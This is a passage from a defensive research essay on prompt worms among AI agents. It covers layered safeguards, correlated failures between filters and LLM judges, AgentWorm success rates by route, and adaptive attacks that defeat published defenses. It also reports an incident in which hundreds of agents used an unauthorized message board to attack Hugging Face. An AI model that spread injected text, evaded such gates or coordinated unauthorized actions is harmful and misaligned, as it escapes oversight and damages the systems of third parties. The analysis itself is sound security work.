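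Wang shows that a shared defect can keep the risk of catastrophe above some minimum even when the reproduction number is well below one. In this model, agents with authority to take irreversible actions start others with the same authority, and each has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let H be the chance of at least one catastrophe in the resulting tree of agents. If each agent starts 0.6 others on average, H is 1.23% when the individual chance is 0.5%, and 0.0025% when it is 0.001%. When the chances are independent, making agents safer can therefore bring H as close to zero as anyone likes.

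Wang then adds a defect that all the agents share. It is present with probability γ, and if present it causes a catastrophe for certain. The total risk becomes

γ + (1 − γ)H

which can never be less than γ. If γ were 1%, making each agent 500 times safer would cut the total risk only from 2.2% to 1.0%. The formula has the same form as the one for three layers with a common weakness, where no number of layers could bring the pass-through rate below c. Wang offers the defect as an example and does not estimate how likely one is.

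### What the threshold argument needs

Advocates of layering can accept this arithmetic, because the threshold argument uses the joint pass-through rate, the share of infectious messages that gets past the whole stack, and doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. Defenders can measure this rate directly by sending test messages through all the layers together and counting infections. In the example with a common cause in 18% of contacts, the test would give a pass-through rate of about 29%, and so the correct R of 1.22, even if nobody knew why the layers failed together. Littlewood and colleagues concluded from Eckhardt and Lee's result that engineers have to measure the system itself, because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses do not necessarily make a system that fails once in a million.

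Such a test has to be fairly large when the margin is thin. The three independent layers let through 21.6% of infectious messages, and the threshold is 23.8%. The test needs about 1,400 messages for that gap to equal two standard errors.

Testing the whole stack accounts for dependence between layers, but not between agents. In the example with 5% strong texts, a single-hop test of the stack would still return the misleading 0.69. Defenders would have to estimate R separately for each text, or follow texts through several generations. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend that tests of intrusion detectors, the programs that watch a network for signs of attack, report results by type of attack instead of for an average mixture. These methods still miss texts nobody thought to test, and an attacker could choose to send one of those.

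Wang's proposal for agent trees avoids assuming that failures are independent by adding risks instead of multiplying them. Supervising software starts with a fixed risk budget. Before each irreversible action, it deducts an upper bound on the chance of harm, given everything known at that point, and it refuses the action if too little of the budget remains. The total chance of harm then can't exceed the budget, however strongly the agents' failures depend on one another. This guarantee requires every bound to be valid, and Wang does not show how to obtain valid bounds. A monitor that shares the agents' blind spots could set them all too low.

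Defenders can also reduce the dependence by using layers that work in different ways. Eckhardt and Lee's variance can't be negative because they drew every program from the same population, so the same inputs were hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and found that failures could in theory coincide less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to a pair of intrusion detectors, A and B. If θA(x) and θB(x) are their chances of missing attack x, and QA and QB are the averages of those chances, then

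P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors and negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack. Detector A misses 10% of the first type and 90% of the second, and detector B does the reverse. Each misses half of all attacks, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss 25% of attacks. If their misses are instead independent within each type, both miss only 9%. Even without that assumption, the figure can't exceed 10%, because the attacks of each type that both miss can't outnumber those the better detector misses.

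Each layer should therefore be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Littlewood and Strigini advise against simply picking the two detectors with the best individual scores. Two copies of one base model with different instructions look like a poor pair by this standard. A model-based filter combined with a write restriction in ordinary software looks better, because persuasive wording may help a text get past the filter but doesn't affect the restriction.

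Layers that are only partly dependent on each other can still add protection. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But systems that took a majority vote among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs. A stack in which any layer can stop a message avoids that last problem, because an extra layer can't cause the others to let more through. If the layers always fail together, the extra ones waste money and effort, and this is dangerous mainly when defenders count on them to bring R below one.

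A shared model also helps defenders, because its developer can repair it everywhere at once. If thousands of agents call one hosted model, a single update that makes it refuse a strong text could lower that text's R from 4.2 to nearly zero across the whole population. Defenders would need many repairs if the agents used many different models. But the update has to arrive early, because a strong text in the example infects more than a thousand agents in its fifth generation alone.

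Models that people download and run themselves are harder to repair. *Compositional Threat Analysis* compares withdrawing a model with a hidden backdoor to patching widely used software, and notes that modified versions and offline copies may stay in service. The same would be true of a model with a weakness that a worm exploits. Replacing the model also doesn't delete the worm's text from memory and configuration files. Until someone removes that text, the new model must refuse it every time a previously infected agent reads it.

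## The objection that security must hold against the worst attack

The example with 5% strong texts assumed that worm texts turn up at random, in fixed proportions. But attackers choose their texts, and they can keep trying until they find a strong one. On this view, a defense should be judged against the strongest text an attacker could send, not the average one.

### What the security mindset asks for

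*The Security Mindset*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008), contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. One of his examples comes from a student who collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. Most customers would be pleased at how easy that was, but Schneier wants people to ask whether a thief could do the same. He recommends a habit of looking at systems from the attacker's side but doesn't demand proof that an attack is impossible. Defenders who rely on imperfect layers could satisfy him by trying hard to break their own layers.

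*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a stricter standard. Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper and rarer skill is to look for mistakes in one's own assumptions and to base a system's safety on a short argument that needs as few assumptions as possible.

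His main example is a computer that checks passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the password file, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still can't use its contents to log in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

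Yudkowsky argues that hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because of the same common-cause problem: a thief who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. He wants one main defense that should hold by itself, and he accepts extra layers as fallbacks if they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack.

His standard allows some risk. In one exercise, he replaces the vague belief that nobody can guess a password with two precise beliefs, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about a million billion equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. An attacker then has about a 0.09% chance of guessing a given password, whichever guesses the attacker picks.

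One could make a similar argument for worms. If no infected agent reaches more than four others, and no text infects more than 20% of the agents it reaches, R can never exceed 0.8. Ordinary software could enforce the limit on contacts, but testing a sample of texts can't establish the limit on infection, because that limit must hold for every text anyone might write.

### The largest R and the average R

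Let R(t) be the reproduction number of a text t. In the example where 5% of texts are strong, the average of R(t) is 0.685 and the maximum is 4.2. An attacker who draws 50 texts at random has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of drawing at least one strong text, and 14 draws are enough for a better than even chance. If only 0.1% of texts were strong, 50 draws would include a strong one 5% of the time, but 3,000 draws would include one 95% of the time.

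These figures assume that each try is a fresh draw, and repeating much the same approach gains less. In the AgentWorm trials, Zhang and colleagues found that the worm's success against GLM-5 rose from 0.48 on the first attempt to 0.56 after up to three. Three independent attempts would have given 0.86. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the rise was from 0.54 to 0.78, where independence would have given 0.90. (The worm tried again only if it had failed to get into the target's configuration file, which explains part of the shortfall.)

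A skilled attacker, however, searches for texts that work instead of drawing them at random. In a dialogue for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes a program that accepts a kilobyte of input. Of about 10^2400 possible inputs, 10^100 make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one. So the share of texts that are strong matters less than the effort it takes to find one.

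Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web application security. The same product could cut an R of 4.2 to 0.21, well below the threshold of one, but the 95% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether it would. If every text has a 5% chance of getting through each time, R is 0.21 whatever the attacker sends. But if the product always misses the same 5% of texts, an attacker who finds one of them has an R of 4.2.

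The AgentWorm results give some idea of how far the best attack can be from the average. The trials combined three routes with three payloads, making nine variants of the worm. The illustration below uses overall success as a rough stand-in for p and an assumed average of 1.5 other agents reached by each infected agent.

| Model | Average success | Success of best variant | R from the average | R from the best variant |
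|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| GLM-5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.47 |

Three of the five models have an average R below one, but none stay below one against the attacker's best variant. The highest of nine noisy estimates is probably a little too high, but nine fixed variants are also a tiny sample of what an attacker could write. For four of the models, the best variant arrived as a skill from the public marketplace. If defenders closed that route and contacts stayed the same, the best remaining variant would have an R of 0.93 or less on Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super. Finding the worst case therefore also helps defenders decide what to fix first.

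### Restating the threshold for the worst feasible text

Advocates of layering can accept the objection and change their target. The aim becomes R(t) below one for every text t that an attacker could feasibly find. If R_max is the largest of these values, then one seed leads on average to at most

1 / (1 − R_max)

infected agents, counting itself, whichever text the attacker picks. This keeps the main attraction of the threshold, which is that damage stays proportional to the attacker's effort.

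It is hard to know which attacks are feasible. The password argument also sets aside attackers with unlimited guesses, but a login page can limit the number of guesses. Nobody knows how many texts an attacker would have to try before finding one with an R above one.

Willison (2026) describes a public contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw test assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If future attempts were like those, one could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 would work. Willison was surprised and took the result as a sign that training against prompt injection is helping, but he notes that it doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. The contest also tested only whether the assistant would leak a secret, and a worm can spread without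 making it do that.

Defenders may be able to notice attackers testing and refining an attack. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to need several tries, and advises logging failed tool calls as an early warning. This works only if attackers practice on the defender's system. OpenClaw is open source, so they can practice on their own copy, where the defender can't see the failed attempts.

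Limiting contacts reduces how much defenders have to assume about texts. Since p can't exceed one, R can't exceed k. If software holds an infected agent to two contacts over its whole infection, defenders only have to assume that every text infects fewer than half of the agents it reaches. With ten contacts, they would have to assume that every text infects fewer than a tenth. The limit has to be a hard boundary, because a worm may make an agent send far more messages than it normally would.

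### Whether a worm has to work on many unlike agents

A worm's text has to keep working on whatever agents it meets, with their different models, instructions and tools, while a text written to rob one company only has to work once, on that company's agent. In a mixed population, the worm's R depends on its text's average success across all the agents. That average can't be higher than the average success of separate texts, each tailored to one model.

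*Mind Viruses* found that payloads that worked on one host often failed on another, and that evolving one for a particular model took a lot of computing power, according to Gupta in *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*. Both findings suggest that R_max could be well below the level the most damaging one-off attacks imply.

The AgentWorm data are less reassuring. An attacker who could use the best variant for each of the five models would have an average success rate of 0.89, only slightly above the 0.88 that the best single variant achieved across all five. Zhang and colleagues' variants were general templates not tuned to any one model, which may be why they transferred so well.

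Attackers might also escape the requirement by using a worm that adapts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment with a worm controlled by a language model. The researchers released it from one machine into an isolated network of varied machines, where it had to find a weakness in each target, break in and install a working copy of itself. Single attempts often failed, but the copies kept returning to difficult targets until something worked, and the worm spread through the network. It attacked software flaws instead of persuading agents, so it was not a prompt worm, but the experiment shows that differences between targets offer less protection when the attacker can change methods at each one.

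### Infections and damage

Even a proven R_max of 0.5 would leave a defender with a serious problem. At that value, an attacker who plants 1,000 seeds ends up with about 2,000 compromised agents. Half of those are the seeds themselves, which no reduction in R would have prevented.

Some agents are also more valuable to an attacker than others. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 holds credentials powerful enough to cause a disaster, and that infections occur at random. With 2,000 infected agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one holds such credentials. If defenders stopped all onward spread, the chance would still be 63% from the 1,000 seeds alone. An attacker who knew which agent held the credentials might need only one seed.

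Limits on each agent's authority address this directly. If the average harm per infected agent is d, then below the threshold the expected total harm is

seeds × d / (1 − R)

At an R of 0.5, eliminating onward spread would halve the total harm, while limiting each agent's authority enough to reduce d by 90% would reduce the total by 90%. Reducing R matters more near the threshold, since lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 divides the total by five. But the formula uses average harm, so it can hide a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

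David C argues that developers should assume the worst and treat any tool a model can use as if they had given the attacker direct access to it. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. The rule limits damage, and if strangers can't send messages from the owner's account, it also stops a worm from using that account to spread.

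### Removing the path

The ideal solution would work like the standard fix for SQL injection, the parameterized query. The program sends its command to the database separately from the text a user typed, so the database can't treat the text as a command. Willison argues in a blog post that it is therefore reasonable to demand complete protection, because programmers who apply the method correctly are 100% safe from SQL injection, and if they make a mistake, they can fix it and be 100% safe again.

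Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for building secure systems around models that remain vulnerable. Each applies the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. In one design, the agent commits to a list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then write to the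 boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient or another action.

But the entry can still change what the email says, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. That matters more for a worm than for most attacks, because a worm only needs its text to arrive. The boss's assistant may store the email and copy the text into a later email, as happened with Morris II. The design lets users decide how many agents the worm reaches and blocks any payload that needs an extra action. However, the worm can still spread from agent to agent.

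Another of the six designs can close that path. A separate model with no tools reads each untrusted document and may pass on only a yes or a no, which ordinary software checks. A malicious document could still cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but a yes or a no is too short to carry a worm. Along that path, p is zero for every text, unless the checking software has a flaw.

A boundary of this kind also means defenders don't have to estimate R. In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls someone telling him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight. He replied that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed, because the system should be safe at any speed. A stack of soft layers that contains a worm at an R of 0.9 but not at 1.1 depends on a similar guess about R.

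Security guarantees require limiting what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately prevent their agents from doing arbitrary tasks, and they think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while agents and defenses depend on current language models. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit for operating systems in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his 2017 dialogue. OpenBSD, which its developers build for security, does less than a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu system does, because they can't check more code than that to their standard. Nobody can therefore supply a complete safety argument for a general-purpose agent, and anyone who insists on one has to choose a narrower agent or none.

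### Disagreements about facts and about the goal

Some of this dispute is about facts. Experiments could measure how much better the best text is than the average one, how much effort it takes to find, and how well it transfers between models. They could also test whether a worm's text gets through a design meant to confine it. If strong texts turned out to be easy to find and to work on nearly every agent, advocates of soft layers would have to give up the claim that these layers can keep R_max below one.

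Experiments would not settle other disagreements, because they concern how much loss is acceptable. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's sequel points out that banks lose money to fraud every year and reasonably decline to spend enough to stop all of it. They would go out of business if losses rose a hundredfold, but they judge that unlikely. Another reader answers that small holes can unexpectedly grow. An R_max below one would partly address that worry, since it would stop a few infections from growing into an epidemic. However, the bank comparison fails if a single infected agent can do something irreversible.

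Yudkowsky himself accepts a lower standard for some systems. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a company wants to build drones that buy and sell goods. The security expert asks whether each day's trading risks only a limited part of the company's money, whether the company could repay every customer, and whether daily paper records would expose a problem in time. If software can't destroy anything important, the expert says, it makes sense to fix faults as they appear. By that reasoning, an R below one could be a good enough goal for agents whose mistakes their owners can withstand and reverse, but a poor one for agents that control a power station.

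Someone who aims for R below one would also expect some worms to infect two agents and die out, while someone with Yudkowsky's standard would take such an outbreak as proof that a belief about the system was false. Yudkowsky praises OpenBSD's developers for treating any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. Taking small failures this seriously is useful even to defenders who tolerate some losses, because an attacker may be able to improve a worm that infected only two agents.

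## How far layers and agents fail together when measured

Researchers have measured joint failure in ordinary software, in safeguards against harmful requests, and in gates that screen an agent's actions. None of these experiments sent worm messages through a full stack of layers, so their numbers apply only roughly to worms.

### Separately written programs

The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's experiment on 27 programs, which Littlewood and colleagues drew on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) describes how programmers at two universities worked independently from the same specification. Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes its conclusion that, for this particular problem, the data rejected a model based on independence at the 99% confidence level.

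In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) re-examined the faults behind the joint failures of programs that were extremely reliable individually. They thought minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to remove these faults. By analogy, giving two layers different instructions may do little to stop them from failing together if they are built on the same base model.

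Supporters of the method heavily criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment used a single programming problem, and nobody attacked the programs. Its result is good evidence against assuming that separately built layers fail independently, but it doesn't measure how often AI safeguards fail together.

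### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. An automated search combined persuasive framing sentences until the model complied with one of 100 harmful requests. The search had information about which safeguard was in place and adapted to it. The team ran it three times against each safeguard and three times against the model with no safeguard.

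| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 |
| Refusal prompt | Standing instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 0.75 |
| Token-anomaly check | Flags odd strings of characters | 0.74 |
| Middle-layer probe | Same as the early probe, deeper in the model | 0.73 |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text the model finds improbable | 0.72 |
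| Perturbation aggregator | Scrambles copies of the prompt and takes the majority response | 0.65 |
| Guard classifier | A separate model trained to recognize harmful prompts and answers | 0.03 |

The guard classifier did nearly all the work. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no measurable difference.

To see whether the safeguards failed together, Alotaibi and Ahmed listed the requests for which the attack succeeded against each one, then correlated the lists. The 15 pairs that exclude the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, while unrelated lists would have a correlation of about zero. On their own, those figures would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

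In the control, separate runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard also produced similar lists, with an average correlation of 0.62. That agreement came from the attack, the requests and the grading. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind that average differed by as much as 0.094. No pair of safeguards therefore had a measurably higher correlation than separate runs with no safeguard.

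Most of the agreement arose because Vicuna fulfils some requests much more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This is the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%. The attack succeeded so rarely there that repeated runs against the bare model barely agreed, which left no usable baseline for the pairs.

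The experiment shows that the safeguards' failures are dependent, but not that a shared mechanism causes the dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a shared mechanism because every safeguard surrounds the same model, whose refusals depend mostly on the first few words of its reply. Testing this would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed, and their design did not isolate the model's effect. The benchmark's construction and the use of a single automated grader could also have caused the dependence.

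A simpler reading of the table is that the layers were weak. Every success rate in it includes the 0.74 chance that an attack succeeds against Vicuna alone, which the formula p = p0 × f1 × f2 × … counts only once. Dividing by 0.74 gives a pass-through rate of about 0.88 for the aggregator and close to 1 for the other five weak safeguards. Multiplying 0.74 by all six rates predicts that an attack on all six safeguards at once would succeed about 64% of the time. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked that stack directly, they succeeded 57% of the time. By this rough calculation, the stack did no worse than independent layers would have.

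Alotaibi and Ahmed are more pessimistic about stacking. In their tests, the attack beat all six safeguards on 47% of requests when each was tested separately, but it beat the assembled stack on 57%. They conclude that separate tests overstate how well a stack protects, because layers interact once assembled. Some interaction is certainly real, because the full seven-layer stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. But chance variation in the attack's search could explain much of the gap in attack success. If two runs against the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point gap is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs of safeguards they assembled, which ranged from 6.7 to 8.7 points.

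Two layers' failures can also be highly correlated because neither layer does anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1. The token-anomaly check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard 786. Without the bare model's results on the same prompts, a reader could mistake that correlation for evidence of a shared flaw.

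The guard's strength depended on the attack. In a second set of trials, another language model rewrote each request after reading Vicuna's reply. This attack got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search, despite having about a thirtieth as many tries. It succeeded against the bare model only 22% of the time, so the guard's pass-through was almost 90%, up from about 4% for the search. That difference matters far more to R than any of the correlations among the weak layers.

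Alotaibi and Ahmed studied single prompts sent to two small models, and they say their results do not establish the same pattern for prompt injection. Their method also works best on weak safeguards, because if an attack almost never gets past a layer, there are too few failures to measure a correlation.

### Rules and model judges on agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that inspect a command or file change before an agent carries it out, a setup closer to a worm's path. The test set had 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of them labeled as actions a gate should block. One gate was ordinary software with 174 text-matching rules. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them Anthropic's Claude models and one OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

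The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and Claude Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and seven (1.3%) did. Claude Haiku also missed 10.5%. If its misses were independent of Opus's, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both models, but 29 (5.2%) did, nearly five times as many.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

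n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the share of dangerous actions that every gate in the stack missed and g is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the two judges together were worth 1.3 independent layers. Complete dependence would give a value of one if both gates were equally accurate, and somewhat more if they were not.

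The judges could also send an action to a human for review. The table counts those cases as misses, which is the stricter of Yang's two scoring rules and the right one if no human is available.

| Stack | Dangerous actions that all gates missed, of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 27 | 1.34 |
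| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 2.09 |

Four judges together were worth fewer independent layers than the rules plus one judge. Using judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model scored between 1.34 and 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models, but Yang had no record of the exact model version or settings behind the GPT-5.5 verdicts. Yang also added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with full records, on two of the three collections of test cases. Its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34. Yang reports no advantage from mixing companies in the well-documented pairs.

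A gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other gates. Yang gave the rule set an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. By contrast, across the four possible groups of three judges, the original rules caught 86 missed actions in total, while the judge left out of each group caught 22. If a request for human review counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21.

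These results don't establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang's formal test for independence failed because joint misses were too rare to rule out a moderate association. The rule engine is also Yang's own, and all three collections of test cases come from the same project. On dangerous commands collected by another team, every gate missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. As with jailbreaks, the cause of the judges' joint failures is unclear. Yang's estimates of how much of the joint failure comes from difficult cases range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

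The miss rates matter more for R than the dependence does. As an illustration, assume that R equals an undefended value of 4.2 multiplied by the share of dangerous actions missed. Haiku and Opus together would bring R to 0.05 if their failures were independent and to 0.22 with the joint failures Yang observed, both far below one. But on the other team's commands, single judges missed between 60% and 73%, and one such judge would leave R between 2.5 and 3.1. None of these tests included an attacker trying to get past the gates, and Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules run in ordinary software, but they block only actions that match them, so they don't close a path the way a write restriction does.

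### Wrong answers that models share

The overlap between judges from different companies also appears among language models more broadly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models in one dataset, 71 in another and 20 in a third, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. In one dataset, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3.

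More accurate models had more correlated errors, so models may keep failing together as they improve. This is awkward for defenders, who would want the best available model for every layer.

These figures describe what models answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as joint pass-through rates. Two filters that can only allow or block a message always agree when both are wrong, because each message has only one wrong verdict. The study makes shared blind spots between vendors more plausible, but Yang's counts are more direct evidence.

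### Agents on different models

AgentWorm provides the most useful numbers on how far agents fail together. Zhang and colleagues ran 150 trials for each combination of model and route, and the share of complete successes varied widely.

| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron-3-Super | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace skill | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
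| Web link | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Direct message | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Four of the five models were about equally easy to infect through a skill, even though Nvidia trained Nemotron for safety separately from the other four. Success rates for direct messages varied much more across models, from 0.31 to 0.96. How much a mixture of models slows a worm therefore depends on the route. If a population running only Minimax-M2.5 switched to an equal mixture of all five models, with the same contacts and random mixing, R would fall by about 43% for direct messages but only 10% for skills.

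Much of that benefit comes from replacing a weak model with stronger ones. A population that ran only Kimi-K2.5 would have a lower R than the mixture on every route. Diversity itself may still help against web links, because different variants of the worm worked better on different models. With a payload that wasted computing resources, the worm succeeded 88% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 42% on Minimax-M2.5. With a payload that fetched commands from the attacker, it succeeded 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. But a trial counted as a success only if the payload ran. On Minimax-M2.5, the worm with the resource-wasting payload still spread in 78% of trials, so the models differed less in spreading the worm than in running its payload.

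The test chains give some indication of whether a worm's text stays as effective when it passes from one agent to the next. When all earlier hops had succeeded, the next hop succeeded 96% of the time for skills, 86% for web links and 74% for direct messages. In single-hop trials on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, the matching propagation scores were 97%, 87% and 99%. The worm apparently spread about as well in chains as in single hops when agents passed on a fixed file or link, but much less well when they had to write the text out again.

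### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board.

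This is the largest example so far of agents failing together, but it is only suggestive here because it was not a prompt worm and nobody has established how the agents converged on the board. Wu and colleagues consider a hidden communication channel between the agents, shared task inputs, independent discovery, and information already on the public web. The incident was a common-cause failure with little or no transmission if the agents found the board and the plan separately because similar systems faced similar tasks, but it was closer to contagion if they learned the plan from one another. The share that joined, about 58%, is not a transmission probability because it doesn't account for how many messages each agent read before joining or whether those messages changed the agent's behavior.

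### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether a shared base model makes layers fail together, researchers would have to send the same worm messages to an undefended agent, to each layer alone and to the full stack. They would then repeat the test with different base models for the agent, filter and judge, chosen to keep each layer's own pass-through rate about the same. Stacks built on one model should let more messages through than mixed stacks if the shared model causes the joint failures, but about as many if the cause is that some messages are hard to stop. Repeated runs against the undefended agent would provide the kind of baseline that changed the interpretation of Alotaibi and Ahmed's correlations.

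The experiment would be small. Suppose two layers each let through 60% of messages. If they failed independently, 36% of messages would get through both, and a correlation of 0.2 between their failures would raise this to about 41%. Telling these two rates apart by two standard errors would take about 820 messages for each stack, or fewer if both stacks received the same messages.

The messages would have to be different texts, however, not repetitions of a few. AgentWorm's nine variants are enough for comparing models, but far too few to show how much success varies between texts, or whether texts that succeed against one model also tend to succeed against the others.

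## What adaptive attackers do to measured transmission rates

A real attacker can learn what the defenses do and then write a new worm text, no matter how many texts researchers have already tested. Security researchers call this an adaptive attacker. A transmission probability measured on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to an outbreak if it changes once the attacker responds.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

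Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches that kept revising an attack based on the defended system's responses, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

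A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that add to or mark up the agent's prompt, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. If an infected agent reaches five others, an increase in transmission probability from 0.02 to 0.96 raises R from 0.1 to 4.8, which is too large a change for any plausible safety margin to absorb.

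These success rates are not transmission probabilities, though, because none of the attacks had to reproduce itself. The attackers could also keep revising their attacks using feedback from the target. A worm's author can't do that at every hop, but if the agents are all alike, the author can refine the worm against one of them before releasing it to the rest.

Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken. They did not study how hard it was. Such searches can take a lot of computation. An older automated method they describe queries the target 512 times in each of 500 steps to tune one short string. The threshold argument requires an estimate of how much work it takes to find a text with an R above one, which their study does not provide.

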